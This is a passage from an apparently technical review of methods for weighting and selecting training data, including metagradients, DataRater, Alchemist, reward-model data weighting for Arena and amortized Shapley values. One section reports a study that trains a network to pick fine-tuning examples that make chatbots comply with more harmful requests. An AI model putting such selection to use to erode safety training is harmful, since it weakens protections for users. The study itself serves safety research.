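| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Worked examples and isolated facts are overrepresented among both the highest and lowest scores. Their individual blocks have large positive and negative effects that mostly cancel out, so each family's average score is close to zero. The averages therefore don't show that the model can't learn the task without worked examples.

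The first column ranks the four arithmetic families in the same order as the deletion test. This is encouraging, but rankings of four items would match by chance one time in 24. Worked examples are the only family in the test's format, so deleting them may have removed the format as well as the skill. Deleting web text appeared to help, but it also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%.

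The family patterns held across seeds, batch sizes and optimizers, and the 86M models showed a similar order. The patterns were weaker once the 152M model had mastered the task, when every family moved closer to its share of the data.

### Where the predictions have held up

The LDS has been close to 1 only for small random deletions, in tests that repeat the original run with the same seed, data order and batches. Nobody has shown that MAGIC is equally accurate when the deleted examples are all related, such as everything by one author. The 7-billion-parameter test removed selected tokens, but it measured only whether removing them had a larger effect than removing random ones.

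Training also has to be smooth, and the range of suitable settings can be narrow. When Lee and colleagues trained the 86M model with no constant inside Adam's square root, the scores were infinite or undefined. Adding a constant of 10⁻⁶ gave an LDS of 0.96, but with 10⁻⁴ the model no longer learned arithmetic.

No particular number of steps separates accurate predictions from poor ones. Predictions were accurate for the 600-step CIFAR-10 run and the 288-step GPT-2 rerun, but those for the 86M model were already poor after 200 steps. The batch sizes, learning rates and starting points all differed, and no experiment has shown which matters most. Anyone who uses MAGIC on a new training procedure therefore needs to check its predictions by retraining. For one 152M window, the 48 retrainings processed about 42% as much text as the model's original training run, although the same retrained models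 can be used to check any number of queries.

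## How does a small model learn from metagradients which data to keep?

A value model is a small network that takes in a text or an image and returns a number. Unlike the counts from metagradient descent, it also works on documents that turn up later. It can only learn preferences that apply to many examples. That may be an advantage, since the patterns Lee and colleagues found across families of text were much more stable than the scores of individual blocks.

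### Two levels of training

The method trains two models together: a value model that weights the training data and an inner model that learns from the weighted data. Each update to the value model shifts the weights in the direction that would have given the inner model a lower loss on the target set.

Let β be the value model's parameters, s_i the score it gives example i, and φ the inner model's loss on the target set. The two levels are:

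- Outer level: choose β to minimize φ(θ_T).
- Inner level: θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η Σ_i w_i ∇ℓ_i(θ_t), where the weights w_i depend on β.

The target loss depends on β only through the weights, so the chain rule gives:

dφ/dβ = Σ_i Σ_k ∂φ/∂w_i · ∂w_i/∂s_k · ∂s_k/∂β

The first factor is the metagradient, the second measures how the weights change with the scores, and the third is the ordinary gradient of the value model.

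Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, turn the scores in each batch into weights with the softmax function:

w_i = e^{s_i} / Σ_j e^{s_j}

The weights are therefore positive and add up to 1 within the batch. If m_k stands for the metagradient ∂φ/∂w_k, and m̄ for the weighted average of the metagradients in the batch, the first two factors of the chain rule combine into:

∂φ/∂s_k = w_k (m_k − m̄)

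An example's score goes up if extra weight on it would lower the target loss by more than extra weight on the average example in its batch. Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, derive the same condition for a single inner step and a slightly different weight normalization. With one step, m_k is −η ∇φ(θ_1) · ∇ℓ_k(θ_0), so the examples whose gradients align best with the target loss gradient gain weight.

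### One update by hand

Suppose the inner model has one parameter, θ = 0, and a learning rate of 0.5. The batch contains x = 1 and x = 3, each with the loss ½(θ − x)², and the target set is the single value 3. The value model also has one parameter, β = 0, and gives each example the score βx. One update goes as follows:

1. Both scores are 0, so both weights are 0.5.
2. The gradients of the two losses are −1 and −3. Their weighted sum is −2, which moves θ from 0 to 1.
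3. The target loss is now ½(1 − 3)² = 2, and its gradient is −2.
4. The metagradients are −0.5 × (−2) × (−1) = −1 for the first example and −0.5 × (−2) × (−3) = −3 for the second. Their weighted average is −2.
5. The derivatives of the target loss with respect to the scores are 0.5 × (−1 + 2) = 0.5 and 0.5 × (−3 + 2) = −0.5.
6. Each score changes with β at a rate of x, so dφ/dβ = 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. A step of size 0.1 raises β to 0.1.

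The scores are now 0.1 and 0.3, and the weights about 0.45 and 0.55. Repeating the inner step from θ = 0 with these weights gives θ ≈ 1.05 and a target loss of about 1.90 instead of 2.

Both metagradients were negative, so both examples were helping. The first still lost weight because the softmax makes the examples in a batch compete for a fixed total weight. Adding the same number to every score would leave the weights unchanged, so a score of zero has no special meaning, and the scores can only rank examples, not separate helpful data from harmful data.

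Du and colleagues explain that this competition tends to concentrate weight on a few examples, because the examples that gain weight also raise the average that the others must exceed. In their experiments with image classifiers, a single image ended up with 5% to 25% of the total weight in batches of 64 or 256. The value model's gradients were also noisy, with a signal-to-noise ratio roughly a tenth of the classifier's. Larger batches reduced both problems.

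### How DataRater does it

DataRater's value model is a transformer with 50 million parameters that reads a whole passage at once, instead of predicting it word by word. The inner models are ordinary language models with 400 million parameters. In each round, an inner model takes two training steps, each on 128 weighted passages. The method then measures the inner model's loss on 128 held-out passages and differentiates that loss back through both steps to the value model.

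Eight inner models do this in parallel. Each one's gradient passes through its own Adam optimizer, and the value model is updated with the average of the eight results, which should reduce the noise that Du and colleagues describe. The inner models keep training across rounds and periodically restart from random parameters, so that the gradients come from models at different stages of learning.

Differentiating through even two steps of a 400-million-parameter model takes a lot of memory. As with REPLAY, the calculation needs products of the Hessian with a vector. Standard software computes these by working backwards twice, and must store the intermediate results of the first pass for the second. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) use the symmetry of the Hessian to replace one of the backward passes with a forward one, which doesn't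 need those results. This reduced the memory in active use by up to 95% in a representative setup, and the running time by up to 25%. The amount of computation still grows in proportion to the number of inner steps. Calian and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method can scale to extremely large models when every parameter is being trained.

After training, the value model filters data. To fill a batch of N passages with a discard fraction of ρ, it scores N/(1 − ρ) passages and keeps the N with the highest scores. For a batch of 128 and a discard fraction of 75%, it scores 512 passages. A large data pipeline can also filter each passage separately, by looking up its percentile among all scores and keeping it with the probability that it would have been kept in a random batch.

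### What filtering achieved

Calian and colleagues trained a separate value model for each of three datasets: the Pile, a varied collection with little filtering; C4, web text cleaned with hand-written rules; and C4/noclean, a version of C4 with much less cleaning. The target set was always a held-out part of the same dataset. A passage is therefore valuable if it helps a model learn the unfiltered dataset faster.

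They chose the discard fraction by training 50-million-parameter models with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the text removed. The best fraction was 10% for C4, 50% for C4/noclean and 75% for the Pile, and it stayed the same for larger models. They then trained models with up to 1 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. The table below shows results for the largest models, calculated from Calian and colleagues' reported scores. The last column averages scores on five multiple-choice tests of common sense and basic science, including HellaSwag.

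| Dataset | Share discarded | Loss on its held-out text | Loss on Wikipedia | HellaSwag accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75% | 2.08 → 2.03 | 2.35 → 2.24 | 41.5% → 46.2% | 45.6% → 47.7% |
| C4/noclean | 50% | 1.64 → 1.59 | 3.01 → 2.99 | 35.0% → 36.9% | 41.9% → 42.4% |
| C4 | 10% | 2.64 → 2.63 | 2.95 → 2.97 | 50.3% → 50.8% | 48.1% → 48.9% |

A model trained on the top-scoring quarter of the Pile predicts ordinary Pile text better than a model trained on the same amount of unfiltered Pile text. Across all datasets, model sizes and measures, filtering gave better results in 73 of 84 comparisons. Most of the exceptions were on C4, where the loss on Wikipedia did not improve noticeably at any model size. This makes sense because C4 had already been cleaned.

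The gains in compute look larger. The filtered 1-billion-parameter models matched the final performance of the unfiltered ones with up to 46.6% less compute, after subtracting the compute for scoring the text. That figure excludes training the value model, which took about 58.4% as much compute as training one 1-billion-parameter model. Even in the best case, someone who trains a single model of that size uses about 12% more compute than they would without the filter, and only saves compute overall with the second model. Calian and colleagues argue that the same value model will serve many models, some of them much larger. They also leave the saving undefined where the filtered model never matched the unfiltered one, as in some of the C4 comparisons.

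How much compute scoring adds depends on the size of the model being trained. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and scoring takes about two. If the filter discards 75% of the text, scoring adds about 7% to the compute for a model with 1 billion parameters, but for one with 50 million it takes more compute than training. Filtering also requires more raw text than training uses. Calian and colleagues trained their largest models on about 25 billion tokens. To keep that many after discarding 75%, the filter must score about 100 billion.

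### Larger models and simpler filters

The value models learned from inner models with 400 million parameters, but the filter helped models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the scores transfer between model sizes, at least over that range. However, value models trained with 400-million-parameter inner models gave better and more consistent results than those trained with 150-million-parameter ones.

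However, the improvement in loss shrank as the models grew. On the Pile, the filter lowered the held-out loss by 0.23 for the smallest model and 0.05 for the largest. For models trained on C4/noclean, the improvement on Wikipedia fell from 0.23 to 0.02. Part of this decline is expected, because large models need more compute for the same reduction in loss. On the Pile, the gain in HellaSwag accuracy also grew with size. But the largest model tested is tiny by 2026 standards, and the trend gives some reason to doubt that the savings would be as large for a much bigger one.

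Calian and colleagues chose the size of the inner models and the stopping point for the value model based on results on C4/noclean, measured with Wikipedia and four of the five tests they later report. This probably makes the C4/noclean results slightly too favourable. They reused the same settings for the other two datasets, so those results are less affected.

A bigger weakness is that the paper compares DataRater only with unfiltered training. Its results allow one rough comparison with hand-written rules, since C4 is the same web text as C4/noclean, cleaned with such rules. The largest model trained on plain C4 beat the one trained on DataRater-filtered C4/noclean on all five tests and on Wikipedia, scoring 50.3% against 36.9% on HellaSwag. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DataRater, whose target was to predict uncleaned web text and whose filter removed only half the data. But it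 suggests that for many purposes a few sensible rules work better than a learned filter with an undemanding target.

The passages with the lowest scores are mostly what a person would throw out too. On the Pile they include:

- text with the wrong character encoding or scanning errors
- long stretches of blank space and unprintable characters
- lists and tables of numbers
- private encryption keys
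- English written entirely in capitals
- text in languages other than English

The last item shows how much the scores depend on the target set. More than 97% of the Pile is in English, so training on a passage in Polish does little to improve the model's predictions on the average held-out passage. For someone building a multilingual model, the same passage could be among the most useful.

### Image-text pairs

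*Alchemist* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar scheme to training models that generate images from captions. Its value model trains alongside a 300-million-parameter image generator and scores 30 million image-text pairs from LAION, a dataset collected from the web.

The main difference is that Alchemist never differentiates through a training step. It trains two copies of the generator instead. One copy, with parameters θ, learns from the weighted training data and the target set, and a reference copy, with parameters θ̂, learns only from the training data. The value model's update is:

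β ← β − α [ℓ_i(θ) − ℓ_i(θ̂)] ∇w_i

Here α is the value model's learning rate. A pair gains weight if the copy that has also learned from the target set predicts it better than the reference copy does. This comparison takes much less compute than a metagradient. It is a different quantity, although the paper's title calls it a "meta-gradient".

Alchemist also weights each batch as a whole, based on the mean and variance of its features. This lets it give a poor batch less total weight, which DataRater can't do because its weights add up to 1 in every batch.

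Image generators are often compared by FID, which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Surprisingly, keeping the 6 million pairs with the highest scores gave a much worse FID (48.2) than keeping a random 6 million (about 20.7). The top-scoring images were mostly simple objects on plain backgrounds, which were easy for the generator, and it learned little from them. Ding and colleagues therefore discard the top of the ranking and sample mainly from the middle and lower-middle, which lowered the FID to 18.2.

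The update rule may be partly responsible. Ding and colleagues suggest simplifying it by assuming that the reference copy's loss is close to zero, which seems unlikely for a model of this size on millions of web images. Without the reference term, the rule just lowers the weight of high-loss images, so easy images would rank highest whether or not they were relevant to the target set.

The table compares four ways of choosing the training data for the 300-million-parameter generator. CLIP-Score measures how well images match their captions, and GenEval tests whether the model can follow prompts with several objects. Higher is better for both.

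| Training data | FID | CLIP-Score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 million pairs | 17.48 | 0.2336 | 0.2752 |
| Random 15 million | 19.70 | 0.2220 | 0.2632 |
| 15 million chosen by an aesthetic score | 17.36 | 0.2299 | 0.2604 |
| 15 million chosen by Alchemist | 16.20 | 0.2325 | 0.2645 |

Ding and colleagues say that half of the data can outperform the full set. The half did better on FID, but the full set did slightly better on the other two measures. The full set also took almost twice as long to train on, because each model made three passes through its data. On GenEval, the half that Alchemist chose did hardly better than a random half.

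### Is the score the value of an example?

Calian and colleagues describe DataRater as estimating the value of training on any particular data point. The scores are clearly useful for filtering, but "value" is too strong a word for them.

A score is relative to one target. Calian and colleagues acknowledge that the learned preferences may not carry over to very different tasks or kinds of data. They also warn that if the held-out data underrepresent some groups of people, the value model could learn to give lower scores to text relevant to them. In a side experiment, they used curated conversations as the target, and the weight of text from forums, Quora and podcasts rose sharply.

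A score also reflects only what happens over the next two training steps. Calian and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight steps and found that two worked about as well as more. But in the final tests their 400-million-parameter models trained for 30,000 steps, so even eight steps is a very short horizon. Das, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Less is More* that looking only one step ahead can push data weights in the wrong direction. The worked example above has the same weakness. After one update, its value model gives a new example, x = 5, a higher score than x = 3. Training on 5 moves θ towards the target of 3 faster at first, but more training on it would move θ past the target.

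When Calian and colleagues gave the value model information about the inner model's state, the value model gave high scores to different data as training progressed. The standard version has no such input, so it assigns each passage a single score that averages over early and late training.

The score also ignores the other data. Calian and colleagues start from the problem of finding the best subset, but replace it with a function that scores each passage separately. As with Shapley values, duplicates score alike, so a filter with a fixed cutoff keeps both or neither. The results for different discard fractions suggest that ignoring the other data matters. The filter always draws enough fresh text to fill the batch, so if a higher score always meant better training data, discarding 90% should have worked best on every dataset, but it was not the best choice on any of them. One likely reason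 is that the highest-scoring passages have too much in common, as they did in Alchemist, though the scores may also be poor at ranking good text.

Finally, all the evidence for these scores comes from training on filtered data. Neither Calian and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues report a linear datamodeling score or any similar test. A value model that recognized garbage and ranked everything else at random could still save a lot of compute when training on the Pile. But its scores would be almost useless for predicting how much worse the trained model would be without a particular decent document.

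## Can a weighting rule learned on one dataset be used on another?

Calian and colleagues trained a separate DataRater for each dataset, so their results don't show whether one dataset's value model would be useful on another. Driss, Frick and colleagues come closer to an answer in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026). They used a small model to learn a rule for weighting part of a dataset, then applied the rule to new examples and to models up to 14 times as large.

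Several of the contributors work for companies with an interest in the subject. Andrew Ilyas, who also co-wrote the MAGIC paper, co-founded Hiddenweights, which offers to automate the preparation of training data. Two other contributors work there. Most of the rest are affiliated with Arena, which ranks language models by asking people to vote for the better of two answers. Arena trains its own models on those votes so that it can rank new systems before enough people have voted on them.

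The experiments use reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. Developers train these models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the answer someone preferred. If the model scores the preferred answer r_p and the other r_o, its loss is −log σ(r_p − r_o), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference into a probability. A model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693.

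### Separate weights and a shared rule

Driss and colleagues learn weights in two ways. The first is metagradient descent with continuous weights instead of whole-number counts. The weights start at 1 and can't fall below 0. Each weight belongs to a single example, so this method can't weight examples that arrive later.

The second way computes each weight from the text. An existing OpenAI model converts the prompt and each of the two answers into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Joining the three lists gives 4,608 numbers, written φ(z_i) for example i. The weight is then:

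w_i = log(1 + e^(s_i)), where s_i = a · φ(z_i) + b

The rule has only 4,609 learned parameters, the 4,608 coefficients in a and the constant b, however large the dataset is. The function log(1 + e^s), called softplus, keeps every weight positive. Scores of −2, 0 and 2 become weights of about 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13. Unlike DataRater's softmax, which makes the weights in a batch add up to a fixed total, softplus computes each example's weight from its own score alone.

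If g_i is the metagradient for example i, the chain rule gives the gradient for the coefficients:

gradient for a = Σ_i g_i · σ(s_i) · φ(z_i)

Each example therefore changes the weights of all examples with similar embeddings, including ones that nobody has collected yet. But the rule adds up separate contributions from the prompt and the two answers, so a certain kind of answer can't raise the weight for one kind of prompt and lower it for another.

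Driss and colleagues trained on 45,000 pairs from Arena and up to 2,000 pairs about science, mathematics and coding. When learned from the same data, the shared rule and the separate weights gave similar test losses across three seeds, although the rule had about a tenth as many parameters.

### Cutting the training run into segments

Differentiating through a whole training run gives only one update to the weights per run. Driss and colleagues get more updates by dividing a run of T steps into K equal segments. They train for one segment with the current weights, measure the target loss, and use REPLAY to differentiate back to the start of that segment. They then update the weights and continue training from the end of the segment. After K segments, the model returns to its starting parameters and the next pass begins with the improved weights.

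With K = 1, this is the full metagradient. With K = T, every segment is a single step, as in many earlier weighting methods. The two-step run from the section on metagradients gave metagradients of 0.125 and 0.875 for the two examples when treated as one segment. If we split it into two one-step segments without changing the weights, the totals are 0.25 and 1.25, the same as the In-Run Data Shapley values. The totals differ because one-step segments don't account for the second step undoing half of the first.

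Most of the experiments used ten segments. On the largest dataset, with 155,577 pairs in batches of 128, each segment had about 120 steps. That is close to the 100-step windows in which Lee and colleagues found metagradients accurate, although their models and data were very different.

Very short segments worked considerably worse. On 30,000 human pairs, Driss and colleagues compared one segment of 234 steps with 234 segments of one step. The number of updates can't explain the difference. Each example appears once per pass, and a one-step segment changes only the weights of the examples in its batch, so both versions adjusted each weight once per pass and by the same fixed amount, but in different directions. Calian and colleagues found that two steps worked about as well as eight, which is compatible with this result because eight steps is still a very short segment.

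Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named this problem in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, a study of how to tune learning rates. Even with a horizon of 100 steps, their method produced learning rates that were too low by several orders of magnitude. Data weights may be less sensitive, but the result suggests that a segment of 120 steps may be too short.

The disadvantage of longer segments is that they leave fewer updates for the same amount of training. Das and colleagues show that, for bowl-shaped losses and noisy gradients, the best segment length grows in proportion to √(N log N), where N is the total number of training steps. They also tested this trade-off on handwritten digits, with a target set of rotated digits and three sources of training data: normal digits, rotated digits and digits with some wrong labels. Segments of medium length put the most weight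 on the rotated digits and gave the lowest loss.

### Weighting compared with selection

The main comparison used all 155,577 human pairs, a separate weight for each pair, and a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters. The target set (STEM) had 6,796 pairs about science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified people or by checking which answer was correct. Another 6,796 pairs formed the test set. Weighted training gave a test loss of 0.578, 15% below the loss of about 0.68 from unweighted training.

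The alternatives were three attribution methods that scored every example once and kept only the highest-scoring ones. Driss and colleagues repeated the kept examples so that every model trained for the same number of steps.

| Method | Test loss, keeping 10% | Test loss, keeping 90% | Kept pairs in which the shorter answer won, keeping 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 1.739 | 0.643 | 80.6% |
| Influence functions | 1.764 | 0.627 | 57.2% |
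| TRAK | 1.023 | 0.619 | 45.3% |

TRAK's loss of 0.619 was the best of them. A loss of 0.68 corresponds to a typical probability of 51% for the preferred answer, 0.619 to 54%, and 0.578 to 56%. The improvement is modest, and the weighted model was still far from reliable on these subjects.

Selecting only 10% of the data produced models that were much worse than guessing, perhaps partly because of answer length. The shorter answer won in 40.3% of all pairs but in 80.6% of those that TracIn kept, so a model could have learned to favour short answers. Driss and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but haven't tested it.

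Weighting also had the lowest loss on three other training sets, beating the best alternative by 0.025 to 0.033. It isn't clear how much of this lead comes from exact metagradients. The weighting method measured the examples again on every pass and could adjust their weights gradually, while the attribution methods scored them once and then kept or dropped them. Repeating TRAK several times might have narrowed the gap.

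Weighting also takes more computing time than selection. On 77,000 human pairs, it became competitive only after its fourth pass, at 58 GPU-hours. The estimates for selection leave out the time spent training the scoring models and finding the best share of data to keep, so the true difference is smaller than it looks.

In a separate experiment with the same 155,577 pairs and the same target, weighting lowered the test loss from 0.663 to 0.557. Both losses are lower than the corresponding ones in the main comparison, and Driss and colleagues don't explain why. The improvement is similar in the two experiments (15% and 16%), but the 0.557 can't be fairly compared with TRAK's 0.619.

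### Should target data guide the weights or train the model?

Anyone with good target data could also train on it directly. Driss and colleagues combined 33,000 human pairs with different amounts of STEM data, up to the full 6,796 pairs. They compared adding all the STEM pairs to ordinary training, using them all as the target set for learning weights, and using 250 as the target set while training on the rest.

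The third option had the lowest test loss for every amount of STEM data. Driss and colleagues describe this as weighting outperforming fine-tuning, but the third option also trained directly on most of the target data. In practice, a few hundred good examples can be more useful for choosing weights than as additional training data.

### Bots and synthetic labels

Two more experiments used a different target set, Expert, which consists of Arena votes on difficult specialist prompts. Expert had 3,000 pairs for learning the weights and only 547 for testing.

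For the first, Driss and colleagues added 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or from people trying to manipulate its rankings. These votes could make an unweighted model worse, especially when there were few human votes. Weighting restored the lost performance in almost every mixture. The typical weight of the flagged votes fell as learning went on, although the method had no information about which votes were suspect.

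For the second, Gemini 3 Flash labeled 110,000 pairs of answers by choosing the better one in each. It agreed with people on 68% of the pairs they had also judged. Without weights, a model trained on 45,000 human labels beat both a model trained on the synthetic labels and one trained on both sets. With weights, the model trained on both sets did best, and the model trained on synthetic labels alone came much closer to the one trained on human labels.

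The Expert experiments also showed overfitting. With all 155,577 human pairs, the first few updates lowered the test loss, and later ones raised it while the target loss kept falling. This isn't surprising, since there were about 50 adjustable weights for every target example. Driss and colleagues deal with it by stopping early, but they use only 100 further examples to decide when, which is a small number for that decision.

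### A theorem about biased labels

Driss and colleagues also prove that weighting can succeed where fine-tuning fails, in a simplified setting based on linear regression. Each example has two important features, x_1 and x_2, and a huge number of weak features with a combined variance of λ. The correct label is x_1. In the training data, about half the labels are correct. The others are too high by δ when x_2 is positive and too low by δ when x_2 is negative, much as an automatic labeller might consistently give higher scores for an irrelevant quality.

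The theorem replaces gradual weighting with an exhaustive search. The search fits a regression to every subset that contains a fixed share, less than half, of the training examples. It keeps the fit with the lowest error on n′ correctly labelled target examples. The competing method fits all the training data, or a random subset of the same size, and then fine-tunes on the same target examples.

Suppose the training set grows while the target set stays at some fixed size of four or more. The expected error of the search then falls to zero, while the expected error of fine-tuning stays above a positive limit:

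(1/2π) · (λ/(λ + n′))² · δ²

The proof has four parts:

1. When there are enough weak features, their only lasting effect is to pull the coefficients of x_1 and x_2 towards zero, as a penalty of strength λ would. Every fitted model therefore comes down to two numbers, which should be 1 and 0.
2. In the full training set, the label errors are correlated with x_2, so the regression gives x_2 a coefficient of δ/√(2π), or about 0.4δ. More training data only makes the estimate of this wrong coefficient more precise. The same happens with a random subset.
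3. Fine-tuning on n′ examples removes part of the bias but typically leaves at least a fraction λ/(λ + n′) of it. With λ = 1 and four target examples, that is a fifth.
4. Because about half the labels are correct, there is almost certainly a subset of the required size with no errors, and its coefficients approach 1 and 0 as it grows. The search doesn't know which subset this is. But the candidates differ in only two numbers, so a few target examples are enough to compare them. The expected error of the chosen subset is at most 12 times that of the error-free one, which falls to zero.

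The last step explains how a few target examples can be enough to select one subset from an enormous number. It also limits what we can conclude about individual examples, because the chosen subset only has to produce good predictions and could include wrong labels whose errors cancel out. Driss and colleagues prove separately that the search avoids every wrong label if the errors are large enough and an error-free subset exists.

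No computer could carry out this search on a real dataset, and Driss and colleagues don't claim that metagradients would find the same subset. The advantage over fine-tuning also depends on target data being scarce, because the bias left in step 3 shrinks as n′ grows.

### New examples and larger models

In the main transfer experiment, Driss and colleagues used the 0.5-billion-parameter model and the STEM target set to learn weights for 45,000 human pairs and 5,000 STEM pairs. They then trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same data, using those weights unchanged. Both the separate weights and the shared rule gave a lower test loss than unweighted training at all three sizes.

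Next, they applied the shared rule to the full set of about 155,000 human pairs. They only had to compute embeddings and put them through the formula, with no further metagradients. The weighted models again had lower losses than the unweighted ones at every size.

However, the new examples closely resembled those used to learn the rule. The original 45,000 pairs were a random sample of the 155,000, so the rule had been learned on 29% of the larger set, and the rest came from the same website, over the same period, after the same filtering. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, one of the two public releases behind the dataset covers votes between April and July 2025. Driss and colleagues suggest that a company could learn a rule once and keep using it as data arrives. Testing that would require learning a rule from earlier votes and applying it to later ones. Arena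 says that people's preferences change over time and that differences between models have become more subtle, so a rule might well go out of date.

The target set didn't change either. The rule learned which Arena votes help with science, mathematics and coding, and the test measured performance on the same subjects. A rule that only recognized technical text might also have passed. Driss and colleagues didn't compare their rule with a simple topic filter, or with picking the examples whose embeddings are closest to the target set.

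The evidence for transfer between model sizes is a little stronger, because other work supports it. *Small-to-Large Generalization* used small image models to predict how removing data would affect a large one. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the small models were up to 1,000 times smaller. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), however, notes that the best mixture of factual and web text can shift as models grow. It reports that training the small models with very low learning rates makes their data choices transfer much better. Driss and colleagues used only Qwen2.5 models, so their results don't cover transfer between different model designs.

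These experiments also don't test whether the weight of a particular example is accurate. In the main comparison with TRAK, each update moved a weight up or down by exactly 0.1, however large the metagradient was. After ten passes, a weight could be anywhere from 0 to 2, and it mainly reflected how often the example had appeared helpful. An example with a weight of 1.6 isn't necessarily worth twice as much as one with a weight of 0.8, and the weights don't predict what would happen if either were removed.

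### Learning weights for a ranking

The target can be any differentiable measure, even one that wouldn't make sense as a training loss, because REPLAY needs only the measure's gradient at the end of a segment. Driss and colleagues used this flexibility to improve how well a reward model ranks chatbots, which is what Arena uses its reward models for. They averaged the reward model's scores for each chatbot's answers and compared the resulting ranking with the one from human votes.

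Ranks change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient. The experiment therefore uses a smoothed rank. If u_i is the average score of chatbot i, its smoothed rank is:

1 + Σ_{j≠i} σ((u_j − u_i)/τ)

A chatbot's smoothed rank goes up by almost 1 for each chatbot with a much higher score and by almost 0 for each one with a much lower score. A smaller τ brings the smoothed rank closer to the true rank. The target is the correlation between the smoothed ranks from the reward model and those from human votes.

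| Reward model trained to | Weights learned to improve | Rank correlation on held-out chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Predict votes | None | 0.541 |
| Predict votes | Vote predictions | 0.565 |
| Rank chatbots directly | None | 0.325 |
| Predict votes | The ranking | 0.625 |

Training directly on the ranking worked worst, probably because a ranking carries little information about individual answers. The ranking was more useful for deciding which votes to learn from. Across nine other choices of held-out chatbots, the median correlation was 0.83 without weights, 0.88 with weights for predicting votes and 0.95 with weights for the ranking.

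Driss and colleagues then learned a shared rule for the ranking from 50,000 pairs and applied it to a set of 92,000 that included them. The correlation on held-out chatbots rose from 0.648 without weights to 0.915. Learning a separate weight for each of the 92,000 pairs raised it to 0.925, so the shared rule achieved nearly all of that gain. Rules learned from 10,000 or 25,000 pairs helped less.

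This is the clearest evidence that a simple rule can replace separate weights, but more than half of the pairs were in the data used to learn the rule. A ranking is also a lenient test, because it depends on each chatbot's average score over many answers, and mistakes in the weights of individual pairs can cancel out.

### A different dataset

Du, Li and Yang (2026), in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, tested transfer between Alpaca and Dolly, two datasets of instructions and answers. They wanted to find examples that make a chatbot less safe. Their target set had 100 harmful requests with polite refusals. They trained a network to score the examples in one dataset, used it to pick the 1,000 worst examples in the other, and fine-tuned chatbots on those. If the network chose well, the chatbots should comply with more harmful requests.

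Three chatbots fine-tuned on examples the network picked from a dataset it had not trained on complied with 48.5% of harmful requests, averaged across three safety tests, compared with 29.3% after fine-tuning on random examples. When the network picked from the dataset it had trained on, the figure was 53.6%, so most of its ability to pick examples that increase compliance carried over to the new dataset.

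How the network is trained seems to matter a great deal. When Du and colleagues trained a similar network with an older objective, in which examples compete for weight, the figure for the unfamiliar dataset was 23.9%, worse than random selection. They attribute this to the competition, which pushed most weights towards zero, and to the older objective, which favoured features that are easy to learn but unreliable on other data. The successful network was instead trained to match a separate score for each example.

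## Can a small model be trained to imitate existing scores?

Du and colleagues train a network to match scores, and their approach can work for any score that takes too much compute to calculate for a whole dataset. We calculate the score for some examples, train a small model to predict the score from the example, and use the model's predictions for the rest. Researchers call this amortization, because the compute used for the first scores is spread over all the later predictions.

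### Why noisy scores are good enough

Let a be an example's true score, ã the score we can afford to calculate, and g the small model's prediction. Suppose that ã is noisy but unbiased, so that its average over the randomness in the calculation is a. The expected squared error against the noisy score is then:

E[(g − ã)²] = (g − a)² + E[(ã − a)²]

Expanding the square also gives a third term, −2(g − a)·E[ã − a], which is zero because the noise averages to zero. The last term in the equation is the variance of the noise, which doesn't depend on g. The same prediction therefore has the lowest error against both the noisy score and the true score.

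For instance, suppose an example's true score is 3, but our calculation returns 1 half the time and 5 the other half. If the small model predicts g, its average squared error is (g − 3)² + 4, which is smallest at g = 3, even though the calculation never returns 3.

A bias doesn't cancel out in this way. If the calculated scores are too high by β on average, the equation becomes:

E[(g − ã)²] = (g − a − β)² + variance of the noise

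The best prediction is now a + β, so the model learns the bias along with the score. If the calculation returns 2 or 6 instead of 1 or 5, the model learns to predict 4, and training on more scores of the same kind only brings its prediction closer to 4.

The argument depends on averaging many noisy scores for each example, but in practice each example usually has just one, which a large enough network could memorize. Amortization relies on similar examples having similar values, so the network can average out the noise across them.

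In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) derived the general relationship between noise, bias and error. They also proved that noise slows the training of a linear model. To test the effect of bias, they trained networks to predict how much each patch of an image contributes to a classifier's decision. The networks learned well from two estimators with little or no bias, and poorly from a third with substantial bias.

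### Imitating Shapley values

Data Shapley is a natural candidate for amortization because the gain from adding an example in one random order of the training data is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of its Shapley value.

Covert and colleagues trained networks to predict the value of a single labelled example. On 10,000 examples from a particle physics dataset, they recorded only 50 gains per example, and the network's predictions had a correlation above 0.9 with the values they treated as true. The benefit was small with 250 examples and grew with the size of the dataset.

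Another test, on CIFAR-10, included unseen images. It used a version of the Shapley value that averages over training sets drawn from a whole population, so even images outside the training set have a value. With five recorded gains per image, the raw averages had a correlation of 0.58 with the true values, while the network's predictions reached 0.81. If the noise is independent of the true value and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of gains averaged, reaching 0.81 by sampling alone would take about 19 gains per image, so the network reduced the sampling needed by roughly three quarters. Its error was only slightly higher on images it hadn't trained on.

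The "true" values came from the same kind of estimator, run for much longer. On the physics data, this estimator was the version that stops each order early. Any bias from stopping early would affect both sides of the comparison, so it wouldn't appear in the reported errors.

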